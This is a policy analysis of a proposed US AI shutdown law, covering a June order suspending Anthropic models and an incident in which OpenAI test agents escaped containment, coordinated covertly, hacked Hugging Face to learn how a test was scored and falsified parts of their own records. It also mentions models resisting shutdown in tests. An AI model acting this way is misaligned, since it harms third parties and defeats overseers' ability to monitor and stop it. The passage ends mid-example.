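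*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Some allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. A week before the order, a US presidential memorandum had directed national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their own missions depended on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* pointed out the contrast.

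About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the order. They argued that it took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models kept improving. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA also argued that the order hindered defenders without deterring attackers, who could turn to Chinese systems with fewer guardrails.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the signatories' other claim, that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. If other models were nearly as good, defenders could have used those for a few weeks. The loss was probably most serious for the Glasswing partners, who had Mythos 5 without most of the restrictions. Anthropic considered it better at this work than any other model.

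### How far the case applies to shutdown laws

The suspension is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. Public access ended less than five hours after the letter arrived, even though Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The suspension is also some evidence that legal compulsion matters. The government's informal demand that afternoon had not worked, but Anthropic obeyed the binding order within hours despite thinking it mistaken.

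The danger was human misuse, and cutting off users was enough to deal with it. Neither model was pursuing its own goals or trying to avoid being stopped, so the episode reveals little about loss of control, where the system itself might interfere with a shutdown. It also did not test what happens when a developer is determined to resist.

It is also impossible to tell whether the suspension prevented any harm. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. Attackers could have used other models throughout the suspension to get what Amazon's technique offered.

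The suspension was so broad largely because the order used export law. The deemed-export rule divides users by nationality, which an official concerned about a cyber capability would not normally choose to do. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an order could instead target an account, a pattern of use or a single capability. The worldwide withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that shutdown orders must be broad. It does show that an order can unintentionally cut off all users if it depends on something the provider doesn't know about them.

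The disruption might have been worse with an older model. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been available for three days. An order against a model that hospitals or banks had built into their systems over a year would be much harder to manage.

The models' return was staged and depended on evidence. Perez notes that existing stopping laws make almost no provision for this kind of return. Trusted users got access first, and general access followed once Anthropic had a new safeguard. But the June letter set no criteria for lifting the restrictions, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Anthropic had to negotiate the conditions for its models' return while they were offline.

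## The case for a legally required kill switch

Supporters of a shutdown law see the June order as evidence for it. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that offered no risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide withdrawal. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. His argument is a good reply to anyone who opposes the bill to keep the government out of such decisions, because the government intervened in June without it.

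The wider case comes from Lieu, his co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran and several advocacy groups, chiefly ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI. Most of their statements are short, and each makes only part of the argument. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

- Advanced AI systems can do serious damage that nobody intended.
- The damage can happen within hours or even minutes.
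- A developer may lack the means to stop its own system, may not know that the system needs stopping, or may have commercial reasons to leave it running.
- Only a law binds every large developer.
- An emergency may involve several companies at once, and only a government could act on all of them.

Supporters conclude that the law should require developers to maintain a shutdown capability and should let officials order its use. The second proposal needs more support than the first. The possibility that a developer couldn't stop its own system is enough to justify requiring the capability. Letting officials order a shutdown makes sense only if they will sometimes know something the developer doesn't, or be willing to act when the developer isn't.

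### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The sponsors' main example began with a July 2026 test in which OpenAI used a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Its models had never solved 198 of the problems, some of which may have no solution. The model behind most of what followed was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

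OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without access to the open internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

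Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took passwords and keys, and copied some private data and code. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from initial access to one server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, shut the agents out and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but did not identify the model or its owner. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look more closely at its own agents, and on 20 July, a week after the main attack had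 ended, it realised that they were the attackers.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then closed off some of their access and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet a day later.

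The first public accounts described one or two models that had broken out to steal the answers to a test. Lieu told the story that way on 14 August. OpenAI's report and the independent one, both published on 26 August, corrected the scale and the motive. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, explains that the agents could already produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not in fact check how an agent had found an answer, so the attack could not have improved their results.

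The correction makes the incident more troubling in one respect, because some agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents wrote in their reasoning about fooling the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no case of an agent falsifying records to deceive people. But anyone deciding whether to shut a system down would depend on the same kind of record.

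### How well the incident supports the argument

The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can cause harm nobody intended, since OpenAI did not ask its agents to attack another company. Lieu thinks the lack of malice should worry people more, because a model that was only trying to pass a test still broke into another company's systems.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026) describes three other incidents, all since April, in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies during tests after a contractor mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Meta has disclosed a similar case. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent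 root-cause investigations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

The incident is weak evidence about how released products behave. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, points out that people trained these models to find security weaknesses, set them a hacking test and removed some of the safeguards that might have held them back. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. But a company in Hugging Face's position could still be attacked, since developers will keep testing their most capable models before adding all the safeguards.

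The evidence on the need for speed is mixed. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an undated essay from the GPT-4 era, argues that "every second counts" once a system starts to misbehave. The 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face's servers fit that description fairly well, because few government departments could establish the facts and issue an order in that time. But the warning signs had been building for about six weeks, so a developer that took them seriously could have stopped the tests without hurrying.

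OpenAI's main problem was that it did not recognize the danger. It could have halted the tests at any point, but the managers who dealt with the July outage did not understand what the message board meant. The company also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In this case, a legal duty to monitor would probably have helped more than a duty to maintain an off switch.

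OpenAI also failed to stop the model completely at first. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything involving the research prototype and closely related models. Six days later the company found one more version and shut that down too. It took OpenAI nine days from the initial discovery to account for every copy it was running, even though by then it was cooperating fully and had help from outside experts.

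The claim about incentives rests more on reasoning than on evidence. ControlAI argues that each company justifies racing ahead by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. A company that stops its model when others don't falls behind, and a rule that applies to everyone removes part of that disadvantage. However, in the announcement of the bill by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will "win customers their competitors can't". If so, it is not obvious why developers need a law to make them build in that ability.

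The best argument for requiring a kill switch by law, rather than leaving it to the market, is that the people at risk may not be customers. Hugging Face was not using the model that attacked it, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a safer supplier. Markets usually provide too little protection for people outside a transaction. This is a standard reason for safety regulation, and it applies even if AI companies are not reckless.

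Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues for a law in the same announcement because, he says, no existing law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. OpenAI has tightened its rules since July, but it could relax them again, and its rivals don't have to copy them. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, as saying that no advanced model should be deployed without "a reliable off switch".

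The bill would still not bind everyone who runs a powerful model. Lieu said on CNBC that, as written, it would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

ControlAI makes the fullest argument about several companies, imagining a regulator who receives evidence of an imminent emergency and needs to "pull the plug" on more than one of them. This could happen if the same dangerous ability appeared in several models at about the same time. The June order shows the difficulty, since it suspended one company's models even though, according to Anthropic, other companies' models could demonstrate the same exploit. ControlAI also proposes an international system through which leaders could warn each other and stop comparable models together. The federal bill would not fully cover ControlAI's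 scenario, because it allows an order only after an incident has occurred.

### The value of a power held in reserve

Nobody can show that a shutdown power has prevented a catastrophe, but the case for one doesn't depend on such proof. ControlAI says governments should build the system now "and hope we will never need" it. This is an argument from option value, the economic idea that it can be worth paying to keep a choice available, even one that will probably never be needed, when the alternative is to face a very large loss without it.

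A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that keeping the power ready costs $500 million a year in engineering, drills and staff. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI emergency that would cause $1 trillion in damage. In one such emergency out of ten, a government order prevents the damage when the companies alone would have failed to. The expected benefit is

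0.01 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year,

which is twice the cost. There would be about an 82 per cent chance of going twenty years without any such emergency. The power could still have been worth having, as fire insurance is worth having for a house that never burns down.

If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year of a wrongful order that costs $5 billion, the expected cost rises by $250 million, to $750 million. The power is still worth having, but only just. If an order prevents the damage in one emergency in twenty instead of one in ten, the expected benefit falls to $500 million and the power is no longer worth its cost.

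Most of the disagreement is about that success rate. It includes only emergencies in which officials find out in time, the system stops, and the developer would not have stopped it anyway. Hugging Face's experience suggests that the first condition is hard to meet. Someone who thinks an order would rarely meet all three conditions can accept every other number in the example and still oppose the law.

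The argument also assumes that nobody could create the power to shut down AI systems once an emergency had begun. In June, officials got two hosted models withdrawn within a day without a dedicated law, which is some evidence against this assumption. But Anthropic already had the technical means to withdraw them. A company that had never prepared a way to find and stop thousands of agents could not build one quickly, so the assumption is more plausible for the technical capability than for the legal power.

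Supporters can fairly point out that a shutdown is usually easier to reverse than a disaster. Fable 5 was back on sale within three weeks. That advantage is smaller when hospitals or banks depend on the system. The numerical example would also need a larger figure for mistakes if officials might use the power carelessly or attackers might take control of it.

The case for a kill switch also depends on the size of the possible loss. ControlAI cites AI company leaders who put the chance that their technology causes human extinction at 10 to 25 per cent. If the loss is extinction, almost any reduction in the risk justifies almost any drawback. The same reasoning would support far more drastic measures, such as the cap on computing power that ControlAI also wants, and would give no particular reason to choose a kill switch. The case for the bill is more persuasive if the possible loss is large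 but limited, because the bill's drawbacks and its chances of working then have to be weighed.

### Two objections

Some opponents say a law is unnecessary because companies can already switch off their own systems. Anthropic did so in June. OpenAI had separately paused an unreleased model that escaped from its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research prototype, and as of late August it was still delaying its largest planned run of one kind of training.

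Supporters reply that an emergency procedure nobody practises tends to stop working. ControlAI would require regular fire drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, and would penalise companies that did not take part. It compares this to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. OpenAI's experience offers some support. The company found one version of the model late, and has since had to write clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Organisations often discover such gaps in exercises, when the gaps do much less harm than in a real emergency.

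The other reply is that companies have a financial reason not to use the switch. The July tests involved no customers, so halting them cost OpenAI no sales. Even so, the company said that its pause in training came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Withdrawing a product that earns billions of dollars would be much harder, especially on uncertain evidence. This argument is plausible, though OpenAI's pause is also evidence that a company will sometimes accept a large cost voluntarily.

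The objection is right that the largest developers already have much of what the bill would require. The requirement would therefore be easy for them to meet, but without checks on compliance it would add little. Most of the benefit would come from testing. California's proposal to have independent bodies test companies' shutdown procedures addresses this better than a bare requirement to maintain them.

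The second objection is that Hugging Face stopped the attack without any government order. It did protect its own systems, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' activity dropped partly because many of their test runs had ended, including those of every identified central coordinator of the attack. Hugging Face also had no way to stop the agents at their source. The agents turned back to OpenAI's network and continued until 19 July, when they gained full administrator control of a research cluster. A hospital or a small bank might have coped much less well than a technology company with its own AI-assisted defences.

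However, these replies do not show that an order would have helped. Officials could not have ordered OpenAI to stop before anyone knew OpenAI was responsible, and by then the company was already stopping the tests. The bill's reporting rule would not have solved this problem either. Even if the alarm of 27 June had counted as a covered incident, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

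The draft bill predates Hugging Face's disclosure of the incident by three days, according to The Batch's article, so it was not a response to the incident. This may explain why the sponsors' main example fits the bill so poorly, since the text has an exception for structured testing. The incident supports duties to monitor, report quickly and track every running copy. To justify the power to order a shutdown, supporters need a case in which the developer knew of the danger and could not or would not act. The June dispute is the closest so far, but the two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused.

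### Support from developers

Some of the companies that would be subject to such a power support a version of it. On 10 June, two days before the government moved against Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay calling for binding regulation. He compares frontier models to airliners and proposes that independent testers examine them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. The law would limit this power to those four risks and protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

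Amodei had previously favoured transparency rules, arguing that nobody yet knew which risks to legislate for. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models could do in cyberattacks. Perez notes that even while contesting the June order, Anthropic still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

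A regulated company's support for a rule does not prove that the rule is wise. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, because established firms can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than newcomers. But Anthropic has also had a model blocked, and it complained about the evidence and the procedure.

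Developers do not all agree. OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, included an evaluator that could not block a model's release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a further essay by Amodei, according to Perez, but it dealt with the pace of development, calling for evaluators inside the companies and coordinated checkpoints as capabilities grow.

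Amodei's June proposal is also limited, because it covers only deployment. It would let the government keep a model off the market or withdraw it, which would be enough for a product like Fable 5. It would not have covered the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because that model was never going to be on the market.

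## The case against a legally required kill switch

The opponents who argue their case most fully object to Congress requiring a kill switch in advance and letting officials order its use. They do not deny that companies sometimes need to shut down their own systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the broadest case, chiefly in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, which the libertarian magazine Reason published a week after Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

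R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises Adam Thierer's general view that people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that narrow laws should deal with particular abuses. He does not oppose all federal law on AI, and in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025) he urged a House subcommittee to act promptly on a national framework.

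### A minimum that becomes the norm

Thierer argues that a legal standard could make AI less safe. He predicts that it would become a "lowest common denominator" that every company tries to meet, and that companies would stop competing to be safer than their rivals. The public would get "a sort of false baseline of safety".

Thierer doesn't explain the mechanism in the article, but it is easy to infer. A business choosing between two AI suppliers can't easily judge which has better emergency controls. If both comply, the more careful supplier gets little credit for doing more than federal law requires, and its managers will struggle to defend the extra spending. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could demonstrate that it can stop inference and cut off users, yet never compile the inventory of running copies that OpenAI turned out to need in July.

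This would be a loss only if companies would otherwise have done better. Axios found that some AI companies are already building emergency brakes, which is more than the law requires. But Perez found that the leading developers' policy frameworks don't commit them to keeping a way to stop a model in use. Competition also does little to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face.

A legal minimum would probably raise standards at the worst companies and might hold back the best. Which effect is larger depends on how the regulator writes the rule. If it lists four required features, companies may add those features and do nothing more. An inspector could instead pick a running model without warning and time how long the company takes to stop every copy, which would still leave companies room to outdo each other. Thierer's argument supports this kind of test more strongly than it supports having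 no rule at all.

### Compliance costs and competition with China

Reason's main example of burdensome safety regulation is the commercial drone. The United States required years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Thierer adds that drones deliver blood to remote villages in sub-Saharan Africa, a use he says American law prohibits. He fears a repeat with AI because American law does not bind Chinese developers. Thubron notes in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* that the Trump administration has also warned that overly restrictive rules could weaken America's position against China.

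The drone example does not fit easily with the baseline argument, which is about rules that demand too little, because the drone rules demanded too much. A law can do both by requiring a lot of paperwork for little safety, but critics would have to show that this one does. Drone operators also needed permission to fly, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would not require approval to release a model. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Moran, the bill's Republican sponsor, as saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

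The direct costs would probably be small for a large developer of hosted models, because it already has much of the required capability. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* suggests that a kill switch might be hard to implement. This is most plausible for agents whose parts run at several companies, and for a developer that sells hosted access to a model and also publishes its weights. The complaint that American law does not apply in China holds for every American safety rule, including those the bill's critics would prefer.

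A broader law could do much more harm. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into their drug prescription analysis, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action.

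Paul's question is a fair one about Kennedy's bill. Under Lieu's bill, the maker of the prescription software would have no duties unless it passed both the $100 million and $500 million thresholds. But if the software relied on a larger company's model, the doctor could still lose the software when the government stopped that model.

### Sudden loss of service

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes mandatory kill switches as a risk to business continuity. A government decision to shut down an AI system could disrupt a company that depends on it, unless the company keeps another model ready to take over. Keeping one ready is expensive because the company has to adapt its software to the second model, check that the answers are good enough, and check again whenever either model changes. It would bear these costs even if the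 government never ordered a shutdown.

Lieu replies that under the bill, officials would restrict a system first and shut it down "only when nothing less will do". One of the milder measures, moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, would help a good deal, but the Secretary could leave it out of the final rules.

A better answer from supporters is that careful customers already need a standby. Providers suffer outages and retire old models, and the June order took Fable 5 away without any kill switch law. The bill would add to that existing risk, but it might reduce another. TechRepublic asks what assurance a business has that a model running deep inside its systems won't break out of its limits, as OpenAI's did during testing. A customer worried about this has some reason to want a supplier that can stop its agents.

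ControlAI wants governments to be able to stop several companies' systems at once. A hospital that used one American hosted model and kept another as a backup could then lose both on the same day. To protect itself fully, it would need a backup that a shutdown order couldn't stop, such as an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Use for lesser ends

Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately against a real intrusion, and far more likely that it would misuse the power. On this view, the danger is that an emergency power remains available when there is no emergency. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which would have given the federal government control in a severe cyber or national-security emergency. The proposal failed partly because people worried about free speech and about creating a single point of failure. Thierer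 sees the same First Amendment problem in a mandated switch for any communications technology, and calls it "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused".

Critics can point to a recent case in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons. The designation was previously associated with foreign firms such as Huawei. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, Ranjith Raghunath of CX Data Labs says the government is using regulation "as a cudgel" against Anthropic. A federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that an appeals court had upheld a parallel one under a different statute.

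The wording of the AI Kill Switch Act gives this argument some force. The draft defines loss of control so broadly that an official who wanted leverage over a company might treat an ordinary malfunction as a covered incident. The company would have 48 hours to appeal, according to Thubron, and would have to obey in the meantime. In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece for the security news site CyberScoop, Luke O'Grady (2026) similarly argues that CISA would have far too much discretion to decide what counts as a frontier AI risk.

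Supporters can answer that officials already have such a power but no coherent legal framework for using it, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) observes of the June order. A statute that names the permitted triggers and requires a proportionate response would at least give a company rules to hold officials to. But this works only if the statute replaces the older powers. If officials could still send an export-control letter, they could choose whichever power had fewer conditions.

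Kennedy's bill mostly avoids the risk of government overreach by leaving the shutdown decision with the company. Overreach is therefore a strong objection to government shutdown orders but a weak one to requiring that companies be able to shut down their systems. However, the bill does nothing about a company that refuses to act. Mike Litvinenko, chief executive of the firm Eximion, told TechRound that the power to order a shutdown should belong to a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds current proposals "dangerously unclear" about who would decide, what would go offline and when a shutdown would be justified.

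### Systems below the thresholds

O'Grady also argues that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is. The harm an agent can do depends heavily on which systems it can access. A small model with the passwords to a bank's payment system could do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions. Someone planning a fraud or a break-in would look for the system with the fewest safeguards, which might well come from a small company or run from downloaded weights, and the bill could miss both. Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047.

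One defence of the thresholds is that a company can know its revenue and computing costs in advance, whereas nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is before something goes wrong. The Secretary could also lower the thresholds later. Widening the bill would strengthen Paul's objection, because it would cover more businesses whose systems pose little danger. The same critic can't easily argue both that the bill covers too few systems and that it burdens too many, although different critics can each argue one of these.

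The bill's thresholds are better suited to controlling powerful systems that act against their developers' wishes than to stopping criminals. O'Grady is largely right if the concern is criminals. But in a CNBC interview posted by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. If the concern is systems acting against their developers' wishes, it makes sense to begin with the companies that build the most powerful ones.

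### A statute based on one incident

Reason reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". Thierer says the system in the Hugging Face attack did what somebody directed it to do, finding software vulnerabilities along the way. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. Thubron reports that some sceptics blamed sloppy engineering and others suspected a publicity stunt.

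Later findings have weakened much of Thierer's argument. The sponsors did cite the attack as a reason for the bill, which they introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. But Thierer spoke before the August investigations, which confirmed that the attack was real and that OpenAI had not asked its agents to carry it out. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed break-ins of their own, and Tech Policy Press cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agent also compromised a client of Modal, another technology firm.

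Supporters sometimes cite incidents that do not support their case. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page for people who want to contact Congress, includes a June test in which Anthropic's most powerful model broke into nearly all of an agency's classified systems within hours. The result is alarming for the agency's security, but the test was authorised, so the break-in is not evidence that anyone lost control of the model.

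A narrower version of the objection is still persuasive. The best-documented break-ins happened during tests, so they are weak evidence about the commercial products that an order would mostly affect.

Critics would rather fix the weaknesses that the incidents exposed. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines an AI that changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators, then attacks the electricity grid. The article, by self-described lawyers and technologists, argues that a kill switch would not solve that problem and would create new dangers for infrastructure. It calls for rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. O'Grady considers a mandated switch a backdoor for attackers and proposes compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. He also wants Congress to wait until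 the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation finishes its security standards for agents. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act is closer to this approach. It would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, with voluntary incident reporting.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said safety would come from open collaboration, with "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Many advocates of open models would agree. Delangue was commenting on the attack, not the bill, and his company's business is sharing models. But his point is a reason to worry about any order that takes capable models away from defenders as well as attackers.

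These measures could prevent many emergencies, and in July they would have helped more than a shutdown order. But they don't address what to do about a system that is already causing harm. Congress could require both these measures and a kill switch. Compulsory red-teaming would even increase the need for a reliable kill switch, because it would mean more tests of the kind that went wrong at OpenAI.

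### The trust-and-displacement argument

Some objections are that a kill switch might achieve little or cost too much. Another is that it could increase the danger by driving people towards systems that nobody can switch off. O'Grady asks which foreign government will want American AI agents once it knows that their developers must keep a remote kill switch ready. He thinks the bill would also reinforce European fears that Washington could shut down American technology at will.

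Critics usually give only the beginning and end of this argument. Written out in full, it has five links:

1. Users know that a government can have the system switched off.
2. They trust the system less for that reason.
3. They value independence enough to accept lower quality, a higher price or less convenience.
4. A comparable alternative exists.
5. The alternative is less safe.

The conclusion follows only if all five are true. People who have never heard of the law won't leave because of it. Repealing the law won't win back users who distrust a chatbot because of how it handles their private data. Others may resent the government's power but stay because the product is better, or want to leave but find no alternative that does the job. If users move to another hosted model with equally good safeguards, the first developer loses customers but the danger doesn't increase.

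An argument with this many steps can seem more likely than it is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each link holds for 80 per cent of the use that has passed the previous one. The share of use that ends up on less safe systems is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about a third. If each link holds for half, the share falls to about 3 per cent. Even a third would not prove that the law increased risk overall. The extra harm from the use that moved would have to exceed the harm that the kill switch prevented among everyone who stayed.

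Governments could also try to break the fourth link by banning the alternatives. But TechRepublic notes that nearly 200 American startups have urged Washington not to ban Chinese open-weight models, warning of higher costs and less competition.

The steps in this argument apply differently to different users. A consumer who uses a chatbot for recipes and homework would switch apps only if they learned about the shutdown power, cared enough about it to leave, and had a replacement that was about as easy to use.

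A company might move to a less controlled system even if its managers think the government is entirely competent, because they want protection against an interruption. It could also keep the American model for most tasks and move only essential ones to a system it runs itself. Whether that is less safe depends partly on how well the company takes over the monitoring that the provider used to do.

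For a foreign government, Washington's control may itself be the danger. Such a government might spend a great deal to avoid that control, and could build a system with its own off switch. Whether the fifth link holds then depends on whose safety is meant, because a system that Washington can't stop may still be under firm control elsewhere. O'Grady's worry about American leadership in AI applies either way, since the United States would still lose the customer.

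Criminals have reasons to avoid hosted models even without a kill switch law. The provider can refuse requests, close accounts and keep records that might help the police. The second link is therefore the doubtful one, since a criminal who chooses an open-weight model to escape those controls is not reacting to the law. But if the law did push even a few capable criminals towards such models, they could do more harm than millions of consumers who did the same.

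## Whether a shutdown order would stop a dangerous system

A shutdown order is an instruction to a company, so it can stop only what that company controls. The company may control the whole system if it hosts the model, but it usually controls only one part of an agent, and it may have no control over a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Where someone can stop a running system

A provider can usually act fastest by blocking the user's account. This cuts off the person or program using it without interrupting service for anyone else. But the user still has whatever the model has already produced, and can often open another account or go to another provider.

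A provider can cut off every user by stopping the model on its servers, as Anthropic did within hours with Fable 5 in June. But customers' own programs keep running, and Perez notes that they may still carry out instructions the model has already issued.

The business using an agent normally controls the passwords, digital keys and tool connections that the agent acts through. It can revoke one key almost instantly, but to stop the agent it has to know about all of them. If it cuts off a single tool, the agent's program may retry, switch to another tool or find another route.

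The program that directs an agent often runs on a machine rented from a cloud company. That company can switch off the machine without the customer's help, but the customer or anyone else with a copy can restart the program elsewhere. Switching off the machine also leaves the model available to its other users.

Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything in it, including the work of customers unconnected to the emergency, and may corrupt the logs that investigators would need. There is no comparable control over the chips themselves. Export controls restrict who can acquire chips, but not how the owner uses them. Perez found no law in force that provides for stopping an agent at the level of its servers, chips or power supply.

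None of these ways of stopping an agent undoes what it has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. Perez suggests the law should require a delay before some actions become final. For example, a bank might hold an agent's transfers before settling them, or a storage company might keep deleted files recoverable. Delays are inconvenient and can be dangerous, so he would limit them to actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait.

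### A hosted model on its developer's servers

A shutdown order is most likely to work when a model runs only in its developer's data centres, because one company can stop all inference. If the model started trying to disable its monitoring software, for example, the company could shut it down without first working out what had gone wrong. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it fairly straightforward technically to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and are writing about how governments could halt dangerous AI development, so they have no obvious reason to play down the difficulty.

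Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in controlled tests, so Perez argues that shutdown must rely on controls the AI system cannot alter. A developer has such controls over a hosted model because the developer's staff can disconnect the machines whatever the model outputs.

The developer still has to find every copy, which took OpenAI nine days in July. It also has to choose a broad enough measure. When OpenAI closed off only some of its agents' access that month, the agents were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed. A complete stop is more disruptive, but it doesn't depend on knowing which routes the system is using.

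The decision is likely to be the slowest part of a shutdown. In June at least 22 hours passed between Amazon's chief executive describing the jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary and users losing access. That is quick for a government, but OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. An order issued at the June pace would have come too late to prevent the spread, even if officials had known from the start whose agents they were, though it could still have limited what happened next.

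All of this assumes that the weights are still on the developer's machines. If someone steals them, or the model copies them elsewhere, an order to the developer no longer reaches every copy.

### An agent spread across several companies

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to buy stock. One company provides the model, and the program directing it runs on another company's cloud. The agent has accounts with a bank, an email service and several hundred suppliers. One night the agent begins placing enormous orders.

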